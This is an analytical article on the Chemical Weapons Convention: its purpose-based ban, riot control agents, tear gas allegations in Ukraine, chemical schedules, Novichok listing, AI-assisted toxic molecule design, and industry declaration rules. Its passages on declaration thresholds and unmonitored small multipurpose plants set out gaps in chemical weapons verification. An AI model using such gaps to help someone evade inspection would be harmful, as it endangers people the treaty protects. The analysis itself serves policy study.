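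The United States, Australia, Switzerland and 49 other countries sponsored the decision. Eighty-five states voted in favour, 10, including Russia and China, voted against, and 33 abstained. The siege was only part of the US motive. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government compliance report, describes the effort as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

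Russia objected to both the substance and the procedure of the decision. A Russian diplomat quoted by TASS said the decision was meant to prepare the ground for "arbitrary interpretations" of the Convention. Russia had already set out an alternative in a 2020 paper, which the arms control scholar Malcolm Dando summarised in slides (Dando, 2020). Russia proposed that members first clarify the use of riot control agents and agree on the meaning of terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and then amend the Convention, including Article II.

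This objection has some merit, because the decision never defines a "central nervous system-acting chemical" and a majority vote is a weak basis for changing what a treaty means. But under the Convention's amendment procedure, a single negative vote at the amendment conference can block a change to Article II. Russia was therefore proposing a procedure in which it, like every other member, would have had a veto.

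The text that members voted for covers only aerosols, though the State Department said the vote effectively ended the exemption for these drugs, Lokmat Times reported. The text leaves open whether police may use the same drug in a dart or an injection, and it does not address other permitted purposes, such as medicine and research. It also does not adopt the general rule that police may use only riot control agents, so it does not settle whether they may use a new chemical that disables people without acting on the central nervous system. The members based their understanding on the current state of science and asked the board to keep reviewing it. If somebody developed a much safer drug, a government could ask the members to reconsider.

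### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

The Russian invasion of Ukraine has produced the largest body of allegations about riot control agents since the Convention came into force. Ukraine asked the OPCW to help identify chemicals from the front line, and the OPCW made three technical assistance visits. The first report (OPCW, 2024) covered samples from an incident on 20 September 2024. The second covered three incidents that October near the villages of Mariivka and Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region (OPCW, 2025). The third followed in June 2025.

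All three visits had similar results. Ukrainian investigators had collected grenades and soil, and two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the samples. The OPCW teams also confirmed the chain of custody, the record of who had held each sample since its collection. This is good evidence that there was tear gas at the front, but it doesn't show who put it there. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW's staff stressed that Ukraine had never asked them to find out where the grenades came from.

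Ukraine tried to answer that question itself with a national report, which it sent to the OPCW's members on 17 November 2026. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), this is the first investigation to link the CS to the Russian military. The report focuses on an incident in September 2024, in which Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench. The evidence includes a video of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, which the investigators found on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukraine also counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022 and says soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them.

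The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Russia's envoy responded that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia denies using illegal munitions, accuses Ukraine of using them, and asked for its own technical visit in July 2025. The attribution to Russia depends partly on the video, though the laboratory results do not. The figure of 14,000 also comes from Ukraine, and the OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of incidents.

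On 25 November, during the OPCW's annual conference, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using banned chemical agents. They also asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, which would require a new decision by its members for cases outside Syria. The list of signatories in Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) does not include the United States, which led the effort to pass the 2021 decision.

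Russian troops have reportedly used CS gas to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their shelters and then attacked them with conventional weapons, a tactic that Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, traces back to the First World War. Western intelligence services reached a similar conclusion about Russia's use of the gas, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The tactic can work without the CS injuring anyone, because the soldiers are killed with conventional weapons. If the allegations are true, the law is unusually clear, because driving soldiers into the open is a method of warfare on any reading, including Ledogar's. Russia reportedly says the accusation is false.

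The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas used in the First World War. The Kremlin denies the accusation. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent under the Convention, even though it irritates the eyes much as tear gas does.

### Stocks that nobody inspects

An inspector trying to prevent this kind of use would start with the stocks of tear gas. Article III requires each state to declare which chemicals it holds for riot control, but not how much of them it holds. States also do not have to accept regular inspections of these stocks. In November 2025, the Director-General told member states that his staff therefore cannot verify that states use the chemicals only for riot control, and he urged the members to treat the matter as a priority (OPCW, 2025).

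The gap follows from how the Convention assigns inspections. Routine inspectors go mainly to declared weapons sites, plants that handle scheduled chemicals, and large plants that make other organic chemicals. Riot control agents are unscheduled by definition, and police armouries are not among these sites. One practical argument for not inspecting armouries is that police forces around the world hold tear gas, so inspectors would mostly find what they expected. But without figures for quantities, other states cannot apply the types-and-quantities test. A CS grenade is also harder to judge than a CS artillery shell, because the shell has no use in policing, while police use grenades and soldiers can attach them to drones.

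States may not even have to declare chemicals that police hold for other kinds of law enforcement. As Chayes, Meselson and Smith pointed out, Article III refers to chemicals held for riot control, so a state that kept a drug only for hostage rescues would not have to declare it. In 2025 the Director-General described the duty more broadly, as covering any chemical a state holds for law enforcement. If every government accepted that description, states would at least have to name such drugs.

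### A boundary for each purpose

Some permitted purposes come with limits on quantity. An engineer can calculate how much chlorine a waterworks needs from the volume of water it treats. For defensive research, the Convention caps each state's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne. Law enforcement has no comparable limit, because the amount of tear gas a police force needs depends on future riots and on how harshly the government is willing to treat rioters.

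Chayes and his colleagues argued that the general-purpose criterion would have little force if every state could decide for itself what counts as law enforcement. The same is true of any purpose that a government can stretch, so a ban by purpose needs a separate boundary for each purpose it permits. The boundaries proposed for law enforcement mostly depend on where the police are acting, whether the targets are combatants, which chemical the police use and how they deliver it, rather than on motives.

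In 2021 the members adopted one such boundary by majority vote, as an understanding of how the Convention applies, and left the treaty text unchanged. The understanding covers only one class of drugs in one form, so it would not apply to a police force that loaded a fentanyl derivative into darts. The police could argue that the darts were for law enforcement, and their critics would have to rely on the same arguments about types and purposes that Chayes, Meselson and Smith made in 1994.

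## The three schedules and the chemicals they miss

Most hospitals, farms and swimming pools, like police armouries, hold toxic chemicals and never see an OPCW inspector. Somebody could check the purpose of any one of these stocks, but there are too many to check them all. Companies also need to know what to report, and a duty to declare every toxic chemical would overwhelm the Technical Secretariat with declarations of common products such as bleach.

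The negotiators therefore attached three schedules to the treaty, which name the chemicals most worth watching. The schedules determine what states must declare and open to inspectors, while the general-purpose criterion determines what is illegal. Large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals have some duties too. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Sarin in a mask-testing laboratory is lawful even though it is scheduled, and the chlorine at Kafr Zeita was a weapon even though no schedule lists it.

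### What puts a chemical on a schedule

Members deciding where a chemical belongs have to weigh how dangerous it is against how much industry needs it. Under the guidelines in the Annex, Schedule 1 chemicals pose a "high risk" to the Convention and have properties that "would" enable their use as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant" risk and have properties that "could" enable such use, while Schedule 3 chemicals pose "a risk" and have properties that "might" enable it. Commercial use increases from Schedule 1, whose chemicals have little or no peaceful use, to Schedule 3, whose chemicals companies may make in large quantities.

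Members only have to take these criteria into account, so they can leave out a chemical that seems to meet them. Chlorine is not listed, although it meets two of the criteria for Schedule 3. Armies have used it as a weapon, and industry makes it in bulk. Listing it would have brought many ordinary plants under the inspection rules, probably for little gain.

Schedule 1 contains the classic nerve agents and mustard gases, along with ricin and saxitoxin. A chemical can qualify because a state has made it as a weapon, because its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent, or because one more production step would turn it into a listed agent. Even these chemicals have some lawful uses. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, laboratories use saxitoxin to calibrate tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning, and doctors use some Schedule 1 chemicals to treat cancer.

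The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time. The state may also acquire no more than one tonne in any year, counting production, imports and anything it takes out of old weapons stocks. The only permitted purposes are research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, so industry and the police may not use these chemicals at all.

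Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. A state may approve one other site to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and further sites to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. This exemption spares universities a lot of paperwork, but 100 grams of a nerve agent is not a trivial amount.

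For Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty judges purpose largely by quantity. At the single small facility, inspectors check that the state has declared its production correctly and kept its total below a tonne. At the other declared sites, they also check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", which is a narrow version of the general-purpose criterion.

A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another State Party, which may not pass them on to a third country. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that the OPCW's governing bodies have affirmed the ban on exports to countries outside the Convention. Both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer, but for up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they may do so as late as the time of the transfer.

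Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have commercial uses on a smaller scale. They include thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, and BZ, a drug that disables people by acting on the nervous system and that pharmaceutical companies use as an intermediate in making a medicine. The Convention does not cap how much of these chemicals a country may produce, but it restricts trade in them. Since 28 April 2000, members have had to ban imports from and exports to countries outside the treaty, according to the American rule reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Members have agreed on some exceptions, including one for products that contain only a low concentration of these chemicals.

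Schedule 3 includes phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient that is also a precursor of one type of mustard gas. The Convention doesn't cap production of these chemicals either, and members may sell them to countries outside it. The treaty text in Acts Online requires the buyer's government to certify that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be re-exported. The certificate must also state their types and quantities, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users.

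These trade rules now affect only four countries. They mattered more in the early years, when the coming ban on Schedule 2 trade gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. The certificate is a weaker safeguard than membership, because the OPCW has no right to inspect a buyer in a country that has not joined the treaty.

### When officials mistake the lists for the ban

A list is much easier to apply than a test of purpose, so officials are tempted to treat the schedules as the ban itself. India's National Authority, the NACWC, describes Schedule 1 in its guidance as "i.e. Chemical Weapons" and Schedule 3 as "dual use chemicals". Reading the schedules this way wrongly counts the saxitoxin (Schedule 1) in a shellfish laboratory as a chemical weapon and leaves out phosgene (Schedule 3) in an artillery shell.

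A loose phrase in a criminal statute can determine whom the police can charge, while one in a leaflet probably does little harm. Botswana's current law, in force since June 2018 (Botswana Laws, *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*), copies the general-purpose criterion almost word for word but defines a toxic chemical as "any scheduled chemical" that can cause death or the other kinds of harm. Together, the two definitions mean that nothing can be a chemical weapon unless it involves a scheduled chemical.

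Suppose someone in Botswana fills a canister with chlorine to gas a crowd. Under these definitions the chlorine is not a toxic chemical, so it is not a chemical weapon. The canister isn't one either, because the law's definition of a munition refers back to toxic chemicals. Epibatidine would fall outside the definitions in the same way. If people died, prosecutors could presumably still charge murder. The gap matters most when the police find the canister before anybody has opened it, which is when a ban on possession ought to be useful.

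Section 3 of Botswana's law may close this gap. It gives the Convention the force of law, including its much wider definition of a toxic chemical, so a prosecutor could argue that the treaty's definition applies. A defence lawyer would answer that the offence refers to a "chemical weapon", that the Act defines that term, and that courts should not stretch a criminal law against the accused. It is hard to say who would win, but a government can avoid the argument by leaving out the word "scheduled".

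The same statute is also too broad. It forbids anyone to "release scheduled chemicals", with no exception in that clause for peaceful purposes, and treats a breach as terrorism. If Botswana's list matches the Convention's, the clause, read literally, could cover washing your hair with a shampoo that contains triethanolamine. Prosecution for this is unlikely, but the example shows that a list of chemicals works badly as a ban without a test of purpose.

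It is hard to tell how many countries have made this mistake. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) lists 143 of the 193 States Parties, including Botswana, as having a definition of "toxic chemical" that fully reflects the treaty's. The OPCW may have given Botswana credit for Section 3, since its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) explains that some countries rely on a clause that imports treaty definitions into domestic law. But the figures rely on governments' own reports, so 143 may be too high. Another 27 states had either adopted no implementing law or not told the OPCW about one, and only nine of these answered its request for an update in 2025.

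### Novichok and the first change to the lists

Britain wrote the general-purpose criterion into its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, and its prosecutors needed it after a poisoning in 2018. On 4 March that year, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement.

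No schedule named the Novichoks in 2018, but the attack was still illegal. That September, British prosecutors charged two Russian suspects with using and possessing Novichok in breach of the Act, as well as with conspiracy to murder. If the Act had used Botswana's definition, the chemical weapons charges would have been open to challenge.

The missing entry did matter for monitoring. Before the lists changed, a state that made a Novichok to test its gas masks did not have to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical or count it toward the one-tonne ceiling. Other countries would have had to learn about the work from intelligence or a leak.

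The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before governments had signed the Convention. Yet the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board told the treaty's 2013 review conference that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Leaving an obscure agent off the lists is sometimes defensible, because a listing publishes the chemical's structure to everyone, including people who want to make it. That argument was much weaker after the Salisbury poisoning.

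Changing the lists is easier than changing the treaty's articles, because the Convention treats an addition to a schedule as a technical matter. A member submits a proposal, the Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council sends a recommendation to all the members. If none of them objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If one does, the annual conference decides. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

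Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia followed with another proposal. The members adopted versions of both by consensus on 27 November 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes this as the first amendment of the lists since the Convention came into force. Most of the additions are Novichoks, but one family is a different kind of nerve agent. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, and in guidance to members the OPCW (2020) applied the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules to them.

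An entry for a family of chemicals includes every variant that its wording allows, so a few lines can cover a lot of chemicals. The 2024 edition of NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 from the new additions to Schedule 1. Listing families makes the schedules harder to evade, but each family entry still misses variants that fall outside its wording.

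The change came 27 months after the attack in Salisbury, which is quick for a body of 193 governments, but nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. It covered a small group of agents that some governments had known about for decades.

### Toxic molecules from a computer

Software can quickly propose poisons that no government has considered. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers at an American drug-discovery company used an AI model that normally helps find medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 that scored above the researchers' danger threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Others were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

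The 40,000 figure counts predictions. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are really that toxic. They also did not show that a chemist could make them from obtainable ingredients, or that they would survive storage and spread well enough to serve as weapons. The best evidence that the model had learned something real about toxicity was that it generated VX and other nerve agents although its training data did not include them. That is weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate for molecules unlike any known poison.

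The experiment's computing is now old, but its comparison with Novichok still matters. The members needed more than two years to add three families and one chemical to a schedule, while a company's software had produced tens of thousands of candidates in an afternoon.

### What the OPCW's working group found

The Director-General decided in July 2024 to set up a working group on AI. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. It worked through 2025, and its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026. The group reviewed published research and heard 26 presentations but ran no experiments, so its findings on misuse concern what the tools make possible. It reported no case of anyone using AI to make a chemical weapon.

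The group's first concern was design software. Making a nerve agent has always required practical knowledge that chemists acquire at the bench, as well as ingredients and equipment that are hard to buy unnoticed. The group found that AI tools can now replace part of that knowledge by planning how to make a molecule, which saves time and lowers the expertise needed. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who uses these tools, and anyone can install the open-source versions on their own computer. The group did not claim that the other obstacles have gone, and anyone using the software would still have to obtain the ingredients.

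Automated laboratories could weaken those obstacles too. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiments. The OPCW group cites a count of 15 such providers by RAND, a research organisation. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one. These systems are still most common in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread as companies sell standard parts.

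The combination worried the group more than either technology alone. A customer who designed a molecule with AI and ordered it from a remote laboratory would, in principle, never handle the ingredients. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might then get "only a partial picture", in the group's words. But a cloud laboratory is a company with a building, staff and records, and it can refuse an order. The group cites one review of self-driving laboratories, according to which the security problems are manageable if operators prepare for them, keep a human accountable and protect their systems against intrusion.

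The group made 16 recommendations. Several concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example in processing declarations and training inspectors. Those on misuse begin with monitoring the field, including automated laboratories. The group also wants the Secretariat to keep a current list of vendors of chemical design software, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without verification, and to make the vendors aware of the risks. The report discusses possible safeguards, including checking a user's identity and stated purpose, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

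Another recommendation is to work with experts from member states on a list of signs that somebody is misusing AI. Suggested signs include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous connections used for sensitive queries, rapid work on new precursors, and making toxic chemicals or new variants of them "without legitimate context". The last sign is close to the general-purpose criterion and has the same difficulty, because a toxicologist may type the same query as someone planning a poisoning.

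### Covered by the ban, invisible to the inspectors

The general-purpose criterion applies to a toxic molecule proposed by an AI model just as it does to one invented by a chemist, so none of this requires a new prohibition. The Convention also forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons, so a government that used AI to search for a new agent for its army would arguably be in breach before anyone made the agent. Urbina and his colleagues were studying a danger in order to warn about it, not to develop a weapon.

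Monitoring depends on knowing what to look for. A new molecule has no entry in the schedules, so a laboratory that makes a few grams of it has no duty to declare it, and a routine inspector has no reason to visit. A sample might also be hard to identify. Analysts usually compare a substance's spectrum, the pattern it produces in an instrument, with a library of known spectra. The OPCW group points out that these libraries hold only a fraction of existing molecules. AI may help, because models can predict the spectrum of a chemical that nobody has made.

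The guidelines for Schedule 1 allow members to list new molecules in advance, since a chemical can qualify on the properties it "can be expected to have", without any history of use. But according to the working group, thousands of potential relatives of the known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside the present controls. Listing them all would give poisoners a set of candidates to try. It would also do little for inspectors, who would have no plants to visit because none make these chemicals.

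The group recommended that the Secretariat explore AI tools to map the chemicals around the known agents and to find production routes that use unscheduled ingredients, which it called "blind spots". It did not propose a longer list. Such a map seems a better use of the knowledge than publication, provided that the OPCW can keep it secret. It would prepare analysts for a new agent and might show members which few additions to the schedules are worth making.

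A map would still not reveal who was making what, so the group looked to digital records, such as queries to a design service or orders to a remote laboratory. Those records belong to private companies, and the group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The Secretariat can ask a vendor to watch for suspicious requests, but the vendor cannot see requests to an open-source model running on somebody's own computer.

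## What the chemical industry must declare

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the OPCW's checks on industry begin with companies' declarations. A company reports what its site does with certain chemicals and how much it handles, often only as a range. For scheduled chemicals, it must also state the purpose, which is the most direct contact most companies have with the general-purpose criterion.

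### From the plant to The Hague

A declaration starts with the company's own production records. American companies file with the Commerce Department online, by post or by email, following the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025). A company unsure whether its product is on a schedule can ask the department to decide.

The National Authority then prepares two sets of figures, which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) describes in detail. The first covers individual sites. The second gives national totals for each scheduled chemical, including imports and exports by trading partner, without identifying companies or individual shipments.

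The state must send both sets within 90 days of the end of the year, which usually means by 31 March. It must also declare the activities it expects at its Schedule 2 and 3 plants in the coming year, at least 60 days before that year begins. The UK government submitted its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025. In 2026, 66 states with something to declare met the March deadline, and six more reported on time that they had nothing, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

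Governments deliver confidential declarations to the OPCW through an official representative or an encrypted online system. They may still use paper, and if a state sends both a paper and an electronic version, the paper version takes precedence.

The Technical Secretariat then looks for errors and gaps, and asks the state to clarify them. If an error prevents it from working out whether a plant is open to inspection, and the state has not replied after 90 days, the Secretariat reports the case to the Executive Council.

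### Who has to report

Besides the three schedules, the Convention has a fourth category for industry, the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). These plants make large amounts of organic chemicals (most compounds of carbon) that are on no schedule. India's National Authority, NACWC, explains that these plants must report because somebody could easily misuse them. The reporting threshold is lower for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant used to handling these elements has some of the skills and equipment needed to make chemical weapons.

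The table gives the yearly amounts above which a site must report and those above which it is open to routine inspection. The inspection levels for Schedules 2 and 3 and for OCPFs are from NACWC's *Thresholds*.

| Category | Activity that counts | Declare above | Open to inspection above | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for protection | Every declared facility | Laboratories making less than 100 grams for research or medicine |
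| Schedule 2: BZ | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms | Mixtures containing 1% or less; mixtures containing up to 10% if the site is below the inspection level |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne | As for BZ |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Mixtures containing 30% or less |
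| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Mixtures containing 30% or less |
| OCPFs | Production by chemical reaction | 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives; polymers do not count |

A factory that converts a Schedule 2 precursor into another chemical must declare that consumption, but for Schedule 3 chemicals, factories must declare only production. A factory could therefore buy hundreds of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical every year without ever declaring its use, although any imports would appear in the national totals.

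### One company's year

Suppose a company called Alder Chemicals has three plants and a laboratory on one site. In 2025 the first plant makes 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the ink solvent and mustard gas precursor on Schedule 2. Alder must declare this because it is above 1 tonne, but it is below the 10 tonnes that would make the site subject to inspection. The second plant makes 240 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. Alder must declare this too, and inspectors may visit because the amount is above 200 tonnes.

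The third plant makes 150 tonnes of unscheduled solvents and 20 tonnes of a pesticide ingredient that contains phosphorus. The total of 170 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold, and the ingredient is below its 30-tonne threshold, so the plant does not need to be declared. If output of the ingredient rose to 35 tonnes, Alder would have to declare the site as an OCPF, even though its total would be 185 tonnes. The laboratory makes 40 grams of a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, for cancer research. This is below the 100-gram threshold, so it does not need to be declared.

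Alder also has to report its plans. If it expects to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, its government must tell the OPCW by early November 2025, and the site will then be above the inspection level for Schedule 2 as well. If the order arrives only in May, the government has to file a new declaration at least five days before the extra production starts. The same five-day rule applies if Alder begins making triethanolamine for a different purpose. The OPCW complains that many governments report such changes late, and that the Secretariat often discovers them during an inspection or in the next year's figures.

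The Schedule 2 rule covers the three previous calendar years, so Alder would have to keep declaring the site for up to three years even if it stopped making thiodiglycol. A company therefore cannot leave the system by pausing production for a year.

Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide were filing declarations in the 2010s. About four-fifths of them were OCPFs, with a few hundred sites each for Schedules 2 and 3 and about two dozen for Schedule 1. More recent counts are of countries rather than sites. By October 2025, 24 states had declared Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). For 2025, 41 states declared planned work with scheduled chemicals (OPCW, 2025). Industrial production of these chemicals is therefore concentrated in a minority of the 193 member states.

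### Why import and export figures disagree

Each export of a scheduled chemical between members should appear twice in the OPCW's data, once in the exporter's national totals and once in the importer's. The Secretariat compares the two totals every year. If they differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, it writes to both governments and asks them to find out why.

Suppose Alder sells a customer abroad 80 tonnes of a cleaning concentrate that is 40% triethanolamine. Only the triethanolamine counts, so Alder's government correctly declares an export of 32 tonnes. If the customer reports the weight of the whole mixture, the customer's government declares an import of 80 tonnes. The 48-tonne difference exceeds the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3, so both governments receive a letter, although nothing has gone missing.

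Mixtures cause other mismatches. One widely traded flame retardant combines two Schedule 2 chemicals and has its own registry number. Some governments declare the mixture under that number and others declare the ingredients, so the same shipment can look like trade in three chemicals. Customs data can also be misleading, because two Schedule 3 precursors share an international customs code.

Timing and geography can also make two countries' figures for the same trade differ. A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's for the next. If a trader moves a chemical through a free port, the country in the middle may never learn of it. Officials have confused the two Koreas, or written the code for Swaziland when they meant Switzerland. Some countries use a comma where others use a decimal point, which can turn 60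 tonnes into 60,000. An error that size is easy to spot, since the OPCW puts annual world trade in Schedule 3 chemicals at around 300,000 tonnes.

The OPCW calls mismatches a "long-standing issue" and has issued definitions, checklists and an eight-step procedure for resolving them. A government first checks its own arithmetic, then customs records and companies, and finally compares figures with its trading partner. That last step can fail because some countries' laws forbid sharing trade data. The Secretariat cannot trace a shipment from the national totals, so it depends on the two governments to resolve the mismatch.

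Mismatches have so many innocent explanations that they are weak evidence of chemicals being diverted to a weapons programme. But a real diversion could look like a clerical error, and a discrepancy of 25 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical would not prompt a letter. The comparison is most useful when the same unexplained gap recurs year after year, which points to regular trade that one government has failed to notice or report.

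In March 2026 the OPCW working group on AI proposed using AI for some of this work. The system would digitise old and new declarations, extract the figures and store them in a secure, searchable form with a record of where each figure came from. It could also flag inconsistencies for staff to examine. People would still make the judgements and take responsibility for them. The group warned that the OPCW would first need secure computers, rules for handling the data, and staff who can tell whether the software is working. The draft budget for 2026–2027 included one new post covering AI, data science and knowledge management.

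The proposal suits the problem fairly well, though better software would not help with a plant that never filed a form. Software can find misplaced decimal points, confused registry numbers and shipments split between two years in a large set of records, and an analyst can check each one against the original form.

### Why chemical companies agreed to report

Most large chemical companies supported the treaty, even though it required them to open their records to an international body. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva during the 1980s. In September 1989, Australia invited officials from 66 countries to meet company representatives in Canberra, where the industry publicly backed a global ban.

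Protecting their reputation was one reason for honest companies to want a system that would distinguish them from those linked to chemical weapons programs. Chemicals and equipment from Western suppliers had helped Iraq make the mustard gas and nerve agents it used against Iran. In 1989 Alcolac, an American company, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol that was bound for Iran. In 1990 a German court jailed the former head of Imhausen-Chemie, which had helped Libya build a poison gas plant.

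Companies could also help shape the rules before they became binding. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working plants, so managers could see what an inspector would need and which commercial secrets were at risk. The treaty gave companies thresholds, limited forms and an annex on confidentiality. American law exempts certain confidential business information in the declarations from public disclosure, but the Bureau of Industry and Security forwards it to the OPCW, which may give other members some of the data on request.

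The trade restrictions made staying out of the treaty expensive. During the American debate over ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large producers, estimated that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. That figure seems high, because the treaty bans trade with outsiders only in Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little commercial use, and Schedule 2 chemicals. The OPCW puts world trade in Schedule 2 chemicals at around 5,000 tonnes a year. If trade in the 1990s was of a similar size, the lost exports would have had to sell for more than $100,000 a tonne. The estimate presumably also included wider losses, such as sales to customers who would switch to suppliers inside the treaty.

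Some American businesses were unconvinced. The Aerospace Industries Association feared for its members' proprietary and military technology, because a challenge inspection can reach a site that makes no chemicals. In April 1997 Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, told senators that big companies could live with the regulations but smaller ones would find them a burden. The thresholds exempt most small producers, which removes much of this objection. But a small specialist that makes 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor still has to learn the same rules as a multinational.

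India, Iran and other developing countries objected to the export controls that a group of mostly Western suppliers applied even to members of the treaty. Members also argued over mixtures, since a lower concentration limit brings more plants under the treaty's rules. They agreed on the 30% limit in May 2000 but did not settle the rule for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 until December 2009. In the meantime, identical plants in different countries could have different duties.

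### Plants and countries that the forms miss

The thresholds are based on commercial quantities, which are far larger than a poisoner needs and can be larger than an army needs. In a UK government example, three plants at one site make 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a toxic Schedule 2 chemical. The total of 60 kilograms is below the 100-kilogram threshold, so the company declares nothing.

Small multipurpose plants are a more serious gap. Such a plant uses the same reactors to make different products in turn, and the flexibility that attracts customers would also suit a weapons maker. A plant that produces 25 tonnes each of five phosphorus compounds does not have to be declared, because no single compound exceeds 30 tonnes and the total is only 125. Yet its staff have experience working with phosphorus, which all nerve agents contain. A much larger plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of a simple solvent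 must be declared, although it may be far less suited to making weapons.

Even when a company declares an OCPF, it gives only a range for its output and a code for its main activities, and does not have to name the chemicals it makes. The Secretariat therefore often cannot tell from the form whether the site should have been declared. Some companies declare plants that only blend ingredients bought elsewhere, or count sulfuric acid, which doesn't qualify because it contains no carbon. The OPCW blames such misunderstandings for a large share of its unnecessary OCPF inspections. It can also waste inspections on closed plants, because a site stays on the list until its government asks the OPCW to remove it or sends a new list.

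Lower thresholds would cover more of the small plants, but also many harmless ones, and declarations already contain errors that the Secretariat has trouble resolving. It might be better to base the requirement on what a plant's equipment can do, though capability is harder to report than tonnage, and companies guard the details of their equipment more closely.

These duties bind a company only if its own country has made them law. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, and its first industry declarations were due about a month later. But Congress did not pass the implementing law until 1998, and American facilities were still filing initial declarations in February 2000. As a result, one of the world's largest chemical industries was largely missing from the OPCW's records for more than two and a half years.

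By November 2025, 131 states had comprehensive legislation, three more than a year earlier, after the Marshall Islands, the Philippines and Samoa adopted theirs. The other 62 had only partial measures or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Many of the 62 probably have little chemical industry, so the number overstates how much production goes unreported. But a country without factories can still have traders and ports, and without a law its National Authority may be unable to make them report their figures. The OPCW cannot infer much when such a country declares nothing, because a state with nothing to declare does not have to say so.

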